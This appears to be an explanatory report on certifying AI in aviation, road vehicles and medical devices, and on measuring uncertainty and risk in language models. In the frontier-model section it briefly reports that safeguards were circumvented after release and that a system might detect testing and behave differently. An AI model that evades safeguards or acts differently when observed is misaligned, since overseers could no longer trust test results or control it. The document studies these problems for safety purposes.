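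The rules for large aeroplanes in Europe and the United States require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". Aviation's best-known number, $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, comes from the guidance on how to comply with those rules.

### Europe's draft rules for aviation

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Certified systems could not learn in operation, so engineers would have to retrain them on the ground and release each new version through a controlled process.

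The public could comment on the proposal until March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed it as awaiting responses to those comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each area of aviation. Much work remains, since EASA's terms of reference list regulations on aircrew, air traffic controller licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others.

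Until the new rules are in force, an authority can attach a special condition to a project to add requirements for a feature that the existing rules do not cover. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* justifies one on the grounds that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components below assurance levels A and B, trained offline on labelled examples. It cites limited experience with machine learning in service and a lack of accepted methods for assuring it. Developers cannot claim a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

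EASA's exclusion begins close to the point where counting failures stops being practical. Under the guidance for large aeroplanes, the maximum rate for a failure that would call for level C is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, compared with $10^{-7}$ for level B and $10^{-9}$ for level A. By the rule of three, an applicant needs 300,000 failure-free hours to support the level C figure with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate that in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years for level B and 10,000 years for level A.

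EASA released the third issue of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft goes further than the proposed rules and adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 (advanced automation). *Navigating the Runway* quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, who says EASA expects no approvals above Level 1 before 2035.

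*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, describes another proposed change, called "net safety benefit". It would let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The idea is appealing for a camera that warns pilots about gliders, because a pilot who would otherwise have no warning is better off with a camera that misses some gliders, provided the pilot keeps looking out of the window.

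The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in Halldale's article. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach a decision. It also wants people to remain the only decision-makers.

Other critics doubt that applicants can produce the evidence. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls it a significant engineering hurdle to show that an operational design domain with many parameters has no gaps. EASA's method divides the domain into boxes, and twenty parameters with five bands each would give about 95 trillion of them, far more than any dataset could fill. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neither NPA 2025-07 nor the joint industry standard provides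 a structural test of whether the document governing an AI system is complete. The missing wheelchairs illustrate this problem, since the investigator found no data requirement that the filter had broken.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has not proposed general rules for AI. It uses issue papers, in which the agency and an applicant record how one project will deal with a question that existing rules do not cover. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with simple functions at low assurance levels and approving only networks that stay fixed once deployed.

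Collins Aerospace took this route with a compact network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function because it is low-risk. The pilot can reject any recommendation, and the function is at level D, the second lowest.

Collins first sent the FAA a white paper that described three things:

- the network's design, its purpose and its operational design domain
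- the training data, how the company collected them and how it trained the network
- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Darren Cofer of Collins, somewhat overstate this result when they present it as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. An agreed means of compliance settles which evidence will count, but they do not report that the FAA has approved a finished product containing the network.

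The example is also easier to test than a pedestrian detector. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so engineers can generate as many test cases as they like. Checking the network against 300,000 answers would take computing time rather than 30 million hours of driving. The three kinds of evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list do not include post-hoc explanations.

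The FAA has also funded research into a more general method. In a research report that is not FAA policy, Paul, Prince and colleagues build an argument around Overarching Properties, an approach that reduces certification to three claims: the developers have correctly defined what the system should do, the system does it in foreseeable conditions, and anything else in the system is harmless. The third claim is the hardest for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights do something beyond the defined function. Their test case is an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway.

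The US manufacturers' association, AIA, wants regulators to recognise each other's safety findings so that a company can design a product in one country and sell it worldwide. It also warns that a regulator moving too quickly on its own could split the market.

### The unfinished joint standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is supposed to give both authorities a common method, as DO-178C does for conventional software. It is still a draft. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. The responsible committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target publication date of 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in June 2027.

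The first issue of the standard will cover only levels C and D, and only offline supervised learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. EASA's main worry was that the standard might arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

### Daedalean's traffic detector

The best-known attempt to certify a neural network that processes camera images in aircraft is PilotEye, from Daedalean and the US avionics company Avidyne. It looks for gliders, drones, birds and other traffic that may not transmit a position, and alerts the pilot. Avidyne applied to the FAA for a certificate in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the project in parallel, according to *Behind the Scenes*, a text by Daedalean in Future Transport-News.

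Daedalean's expected certification date has slipped repeatedly. Warwick, in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*, reported that the company expected certification by the end of 2024 or early in 2025. By June 2025, the forecast was the end of 2025, according to AIN's promotional article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which gives the target as level C.

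AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported later in 2025 that the system had passed two of the four audits, that the third was to begin that summer, and that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In August 2025, Destinus, a Dutch drone manufacturer, announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in its own aircraft. No certificate appears to have been announced since.

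The delay does not show that the detector is unsafe, because it was one of the first systems of its kind and the authorities had to develop their methods while they assessed it. But nearly five years after the application, no camera network is publicly known to have completed the process at level C. EASA's September 2026 overview for Asia-Pacific authorities lists concept papers, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

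### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. Articles 9 to 15 contain its technical requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many safety components.

Article 9 requires developers to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This nearly requires a numerical limit, but the developer chooses the number. A company could set a threshold of one missed conflict in 100, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that this was inappropriate.

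Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also examine how they collected, labelled and cleaned the data. A filter that removed wheelchair users would be hard to defend under this article. Article 11 requires technical documentation, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

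The Act's requirements for explanation are modest. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must state its accuracy and describe any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires that people can oversee, override and stop the system. Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, such as a refusal of credit. This right does not cover errors by AI components in products such as cars.

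Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and makes developers declare accuracy figures in the instructions. It does not require calibrated confidence scores, coverage guarantees or formal proofs. It also does not require a confidence interval around the declared accuracy, so a developer could report 99% whether it tested 100 cases or 100,000.

These articles apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones under the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response, and wants a framework that it can later extend to other areas. Similar articles cover road vehicles. Medical devices that need an outside assessment fall directly under the Act, although in December 2025 the Commission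 proposed moving them to the indirect route.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has delayed the Act's high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

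One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards. Once the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline and adopted emergency measures that October, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Without the standards, each developer has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means and how to measure it.

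### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 157 has been in force since 2021 and is binding in countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's constant attention. The system must not cause a collision that a competent and careful driver could foresee and prevent. It may operate only where pedestrians are banned, but it must still avoid a pedestrian in plain view who walks into the road at up to 5 km/h.

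That is a limit on behaviour in a defined scenario, and the manufacturer demonstrates compliance through tests and audits. The regulation does not set a permitted miss rate. The car must record events such as emergency manoeuvres and detected collisions, but it does not have to store the camera images or scores that an investigator would need to explain a miss.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. The draft is based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and in-service monitoring.

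The EU has gone further by publishing a number. A footnote in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting them on the market. Manufacturers can use another measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The US road death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour, so the European figure is roughly three times stricter. Even Waymo's fleet has not yet driven enough hours to confirm such a rate.

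Two voluntary documents describe how to build a safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends automotive safety standards to AI. It explains how to derive requirements for an AI component from the vehicle's hazards, manage the component's data and assemble the evidence. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, lists what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, including indicators that the manufacturer tracks after launch. Both let the manufacturer set the acceptable failure rate. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, so no federal agency has to approve a driving system before it goes on sale.

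### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, which gives it far more experience of approving AI than any aviation authority. For higher-risk devices, a company must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most others, it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither test includes a fixed accuracy figure.

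The agency has nonetheless accepted numerical targets for individual devices. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Before the trial, the developers set targets of 85% for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and 82.5% for specificity (the share without it that it clears). Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients and measured a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could have been below the 85% target.

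Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that companies report such intervals, give results for subgroups of patients and describe how they will monitor performance after launch. The recommendations would not bind companies even once finalized.

Pre-approved updates have a firmer legal basis. A 2022 amendment to US law allows the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In its final guidance, first issued in December 2024, the agency describes three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose the plan for software that detects bleeding on brain scans allows retraining for new scanners and requires a sensitivity of at least 90% on a fresh test set. The manufacturer could release an update that reaches 92% without a new application, as long as it follows the rest of the plan,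 but the plan would not cover an update that reaches 88%.

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The FDA does not review exempt software, so an explanation can replace evidence of performance instead of adding to it. This is questionable if clinicians cannot tell a good explanation from a bad one.

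### How far the law goes beyond explainability

The table compares the duties in each sector. "Law" means a binding requirement, but the AI Act's requirements apply only from the dates above.

| Duty | Aviation | Road vehicles | Medical devices (US) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain outputs | European guidance and draft rules | None | No general duty | Law: users must be able to interpret outputs |
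| State accuracy or uncertainty | European guidance: generalisation bounds | Law: evidence of safe performance | Law: evidence of performance. Draft guidance: confidence intervals | Law: accuracy only |
| Prove limits | Guidance: evidence for the whole operational design domain | Law: tests in set scenarios, but no mathematical proof | None | None |
| Keep records | Law: design records. Draft: records of AI performance | Law: log of driving events | Law: design records and reports of serious harm | Law: documentation and automatic logs |
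| Meet a numerical target | Guidance: $10^{-9}$ per hour for catastrophic failures | Indicative: $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour in the EU | Case by case | Law: thresholds that the developer chooses |

Lawmakers have gone furthest in requiring records, which are compulsory in some form in every sector. Records are easy to require, and an inspector can check that they exist without understanding the model. Many laws also require evidence of performance, usually without setting a pass mark. None of these laws makes mathematical proof or calibrated uncertainty a general requirement, although both are widely researched. Legal requirements therefore already go beyond explainability, but mostly to documentation and testing. In aviation, nearly all AI-specific requirements are still guidance or drafts.

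### Should regulators set numbers?

The best reason for a numerical requirement is that it stops developers from choosing their own pass mark after seeing the results. It also applies equally to any technology, so a manufacturer that replaces a neural network with a laser scanner faces the same test. Finally, it makes the accepted risk public, whereas under a requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy" someone still has to decide how many people the system may injure, but that decision is hidden.

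When a rule limits the miss rate without stating a confidence level, a detector that exceeds the limit can easily pass a test by luck. If the detector's true miss rate is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, twice the limit, it has an 82% chance of getting through 10,000 conflicts without a miss, but only about a 0.2% chance of getting through 300,000. A useful rule would therefore specify the size of the test as well as the rate.

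The choice of unit can also weaken a rule. On motorways, the hypothetical car might encounter a pedestrian conflict only once every 10,000 hours, so its hourly limit would allow it to miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the manufacturer later allows the car into towns, a certificate based on the hourly figure would be little evidence that it is safe there. The average miss rate can also be low even when the rate for wheelchair users is high, so a regulator would need separate limits for some groups.

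Opponents also argue that test results cannot establish the kind of safety that aviation needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues, in relation to EASA's objectives, that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. Testing indeed cannot provide certainty, but stating a failure rate does not require it. The objection is more persuasive for very rare failures. If a law required a camera network to meet a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, applicants could not measure that rate and would have to rely partly on assumptions, such as the independence of two sensors.

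Regulators could reasonably set numerical limits where a test can confirm them. A fixed pass mark with a stated confidence is feasible for level C functions, emergency braking in defined scenarios, and most diagnostic software. For rarer failures, regulators could require a limit on the whole system's failure rate, supported by design evidence and an independent fallback, and then check it against failures in service. The FDA's change control plans offer a model for that check, because the company and the regulator agree in advance on what an update has to achieve. A similar plan for a car could set the number of misses in the first million hours that would require the manufacturer to withdraw the system.

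## Whether language models and frontier systems can meet the same requirements

A limit of one miss in 100,000 conflicts makes sense only if people agree on what counts as a conflict and as a miss. They can agree for a pedestrian detector, which performs one task on one kind of input. A language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has no fixed task. The same model may summarise a patient's notes and write software. Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, can also act on computers by running the programs they write.

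### What changes with a general-purpose model

EASA's method starts from a list of operating conditions. Nobody can draw up that list for a general-purpose model, because users can type anything. The output is also open-ended, and one answer may contain nine correct sentences and one dangerous mistake, so testers have to define what an error is before they can count errors.

Most developers of leading models do not disclose their training data. A hospital that tests such a model on published exam questions cannot rule out that the model was trained on the answers. It can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but it still cannot trace a wrong answer to a faulty training document.

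The hazards are different too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hazards of incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. The hazards of a pedestrian detector are mainly hazards of incompetence. A model that helps a criminal break into a company's network has made no error in the usual sense, and a more capable model would do more damage. A capable system may also meet its objective in a way its designers never considered.

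Deliberate misuse makes an average failure rate much less informative. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one random request in 100,000, an attacker who sends 100,000 such requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. An attacker who chooses the requests cleverly will do better. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior testing. They also warn that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it did, the rule of three would not apply, however long the test ran, because the rule assumes that the test resembles real use.

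Some uses are much narrower. If an airline's engineers use a language model only to find passages in a maintenance manual, and other software blocks every other request, the airline can describe the domain, sample realistic questions and count wrong answers, much as it would for any other AI component.

### Counting meanings instead of words

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but the probability of a whole sentence does not directly measure confidence in its content, because it also depends on the wording. "The dose is 500 mg" and "Give half a gram" mean the same thing, yet the model divides probability between them.

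Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford addressed this in 2024 with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers have the same meaning if each implies the other.
3. The software groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups.

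If $p(c)$ is the probability of all answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

In the simplest version, $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose a clinician asks for the usual dose of a drug and the model gives ten differently worded answers. Eight mean 500 mg, one means 250 mg and one means 1 g. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers, while grouping them by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.92 bits.

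Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy. Even with semantic entropy, a randomly chosen wrong answer therefore looked more certain than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five. The models tested date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The method misses an error that the model repeats in every answer, just as an ensemble gives no warning when all its networks miss the same wheelchair. If many training documents repeat an outdated dose, all ten answers may give that dose, and the semantic entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues claimed only that the method detects arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

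### Stated confidence and the reward for guessing

A user can also ask a model how sure it is, but training affects how reliable its answer is. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured a calibration error of 0.7% on multiple-choice questions before the final stage of training, which used human feedback, and 7.4% afterwards. OpenAI calculated both errors from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, not from confidence stated in words.

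In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors are a statistical consequence of how models learn. For example, a model can't work out a missing birthday from other birthdays because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

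"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of these errors to how models are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and otherwise declined to answer. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

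Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 90% means a deduction of 9 points, and one of 99% means a deduction of 99. This would suit safety-critical uses, because an operator could set the threshold according to how harmful an error would be.

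Mehul Damani and colleagues applied a similar idea to training in 2025. They found that rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse. In their alternative, the model states a confidence $q$ with its answer and loses the squared difference between $q$ and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

It is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. In their tests, this improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A hospital would still have to check calibration on its own questions, since calibration can fail under distribution shift.

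### Conformal guarantees for generated text

Conformal prediction for a classifier produces a set of possible answers, but a set of twenty different medical summaries would be little use to a doctor. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed deleting doubtful claims from a single answer instead. The software splits the answer into claims and gives each a confidence score. For every calibration question, people check the claims, and engineers find the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false ones.

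With 99 calibration questions and an error allowance of 10%, the engineers use the 90th smallest of these thresholds. By the same ranking argument, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in the next answer is true. Mohri and Hashimoto obtained guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the text.

Deleting a claim can ruin a chain of reasoning if later steps depend on it. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) therefore keep a step only if they also keep the steps that support it. On mathematical problems, they reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard and retained at least 80% of the claims.

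Collecting calibration cases is much easier for text than for roads. At five minutes per question, specialists could work through the 99,999 questions needed for an allowance of $10^{-5}$ in about 8,300 hours, compared with ten million hours of driving for the pedestrian detector. But the threshold would then be the highest score in the whole set, so a single false claim with a very high score would make the software delete nearly every claim.

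An empty answer also counts as correct because it contains no false claims, and the guarantee still holds if the software deletes a warning such as "do not take this with alcohol". The guarantee assumes that the next question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for questions that produce confident falsehoods.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can provide useful evidence, but they consider it insufficient for the most capable systems. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas better theory has since reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want AI systems to carry a quantitative guarantee, which requires three things:

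- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that anyone can check.

For the hypothetical car, the world model would have to describe how people and vehicles move and how a street scene becomes a camera image. The specification could be the limit of $10^{-7}$ failures to brake per hour. The verifier would have to show that the car meets this limit in the world the model describes.

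This is more ambitious than the network proofs described earlier, most of which concern only a network's inputs and outputs. It may be easier in one respect, because the verifier can check a proposed action instead of the network that proposed it. The network can therefore be of any size, and nobody has to understand its weights.

The components can vary greatly in quality. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 1, the model is an opaque trained simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4, engineers have proved that it is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete account of everything people might want.

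Engineers already write precise specifications for robots that must not collide and for medical device software. Writing a precise specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A specification forbidding advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

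### Whether anyone can prove the world model right

A proof about a car in a simulated city guarantees safety on a real street only if the simulation is accurate in every way that matters. No mathematical proof can establish that accuracy, because whether a simulation matches the real world is an empirical question. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

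Proponents of verifying AI systems against a world model make three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Where nobody can assign probabilities, as with much human behaviour, the model can list a range of possible behaviours and the verifier can check them all. The second is that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The third is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

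The first reply comes with a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the car's world model works in steps of one second, an hour has 3,600 steps, so keeping the chance of a modelling error below $10^{-7}$ per hour requires an $\varepsilon$ of about $2.8 \times 10^{-11}$. By the rule of three, confirming this by observation takes about $10^{11}$ seconds without an error, or 30 million hours, the same time it would take to test the car directly.

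Validating a world model may still be worthwhile, because engineers could reuse the model for every new version of the driving software, whereas a road test starts again after each major change. Many modelling errors would also be harmless. But for very rare failures, the proof only moves the measurement problem from the AI component to the world model.

The second reply is less convincing because a system can cause great harm with a plan that works one time in ten, while a safety guarantee has to hold almost every time.

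Dalrymple developed this approach at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, whose Safeguarded AI programme began with a budget of £59 million. The programme has funded mathematical languages for building world models and work on narrower engineering problems. It does not appear to have produced a safety guarantee for a general-purpose model by 2026.

### Combining records from different suppliers

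A company that builds a product on someone else's language model may add its own documents, a search tool and a filter. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes attaching a machine-readable safety claim to each part. Each claim names the property, the test, the result and the conditions, and includes a cryptographic hash of the file tested. Software then combines the claims and blocks a release that breaks the company's policy.

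Zhao's proposal allows for a claim's meaning to change during development. Whether a dataset contains personal information is a yes-or-no question, but a model trained on it has some probability of revealing that information. Zhao therefore replaces the yes-or-no claim about the data with a measured score for the model, such as how well it resists attempts to extract memorised text.

Combining scores is harder. Zhao suggests, as a conservative rule, that two models in a voting system with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 could receive a joint score of 0.6. But if both models have to be right, 0.6 can be too high. When their errors fall on different inputs, they may both be right only 40% of the time. The joint score would then be wrong even though the records showed exactly which models the company had combined.

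### Probabilistic risk assessment without component failure rates

Assessors of nuclear power stations combine known failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often the core might be damaged. Wisakanto and colleagues adapt this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to general-purpose AI. They explain that the usual calculation doesn't carry over because a neural network cannot easily be divided into parts with separate failure rates, further training can change its behaviour, and an advanced system may find routes to failure that nobody put in the fault tree.

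Their assessors therefore trace possible paths from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to eventual harm in society. They place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, usually spanning a factor of ten, and record their reasons. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise the likelihood calculation as

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

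Suppose an assessor estimates these three probabilities at 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.001 to 0.01. Their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A range this wide can show whether the risk is acceptable if the limit is one in a hundred, but not if the limit is one in a hundred thousand, which falls inside the range.

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over precision, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for a first survey of the risks, but it does not give a regulator a failure rate comparable to those for aircraft.

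### A ransomware estimate worked through

Murray's team, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, aim for more exact figures. They split a risk into four factors, estimate each without AI, and then estimate how AI would change it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The table gives the paper's estimates for ransomware attacks that small criminal groups carry out on small and medium-sized companies without using AI. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The values for ransom and recovery costs are added together.

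| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.35 million | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |

They put the chance that an attempt succeeds at 6.4%, so the simplest estimate of the annual harm is

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$0.8\text{ million} \approx \$102\text{ million}.$$

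Using all the low values gives $1.7 million, and using all the high ones gives $2.4 billion, but the factors are unlikely to all be at their extremes. If the factors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of outcomes runs from about $7 million to $600 million. Murray and colleagues get their main results from a simulation that draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times.

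The 6.4% is also the product of eleven probabilities, one for each step. Two of the steps almost always succeed, so the other nine have an average success rate of about 74%. The experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, which avoids treating the steps as independent, but small errors in the estimates still accumulate. If each of the nine probabilities were five percentage points higher, the overall chance would be about 12%, nearly double.

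Some of the inputs are guesses based on other guesses. To get ten groups, the researchers assumed that about 700 individuals and groups carry out such attacks, counted 200 of them as groups of the right size, then kept 40% of those, 40% of the remainder and 29% of what was left. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200.

They check the result against outside data. If all such attackers earned similar amounts, the model would imply about $600 million in ransom payments worldwide each year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This is reassuring, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled cost. The check doesn't cover the rest, which is the victims' cost of recovery.

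### From benchmark scores to expected harm

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark links a score to a concrete threat, such as whether a model could help criminals attack critical infrastructure. To address this for the ransomware scenario, Murray's team had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how each factor would change if criminals had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task and all the easier ones. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

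There were too many estimates for the experts to make, so for the other eight scenarios the team asked a language model to play five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' figures for the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

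With the best AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely number of criminal groups rose from 10 to 12, with a range from about 4 to 58. Multiplying their most likely values for each step gives a success rate of about 11%, compared with 6.4% without AI. Murray and colleagues warn that this product is not a proper average, so they simulate the whole distribution. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these figures are out of date.

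In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers also found that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. For a quantity with limits $a$ and $b$ and most likely value $m$, they use a distribution with mean

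$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. Narrowing the limits to 5 and 15 lowers the mean to 10, even though the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent benefit of AI could therefore come from how the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty.

### The charge of false precision

A figure of $102 million looks far more certain than the guesses it is based on. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that assessors should use broad bands for new or very rare events because there are no records to derive precise probabilities from. Murray and colleagues partly concede the point by advising against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

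They defend numerical estimates as easier to correct than verbal ones. When two experts disagree about a risk, separate estimates for each factor show whether they differ over the number of attackers or the chance of success. Murray and colleagues add that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, people can see that it was wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

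They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates by falsifying three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and the falsified estimates may have been easier to spot than honest mistakes.

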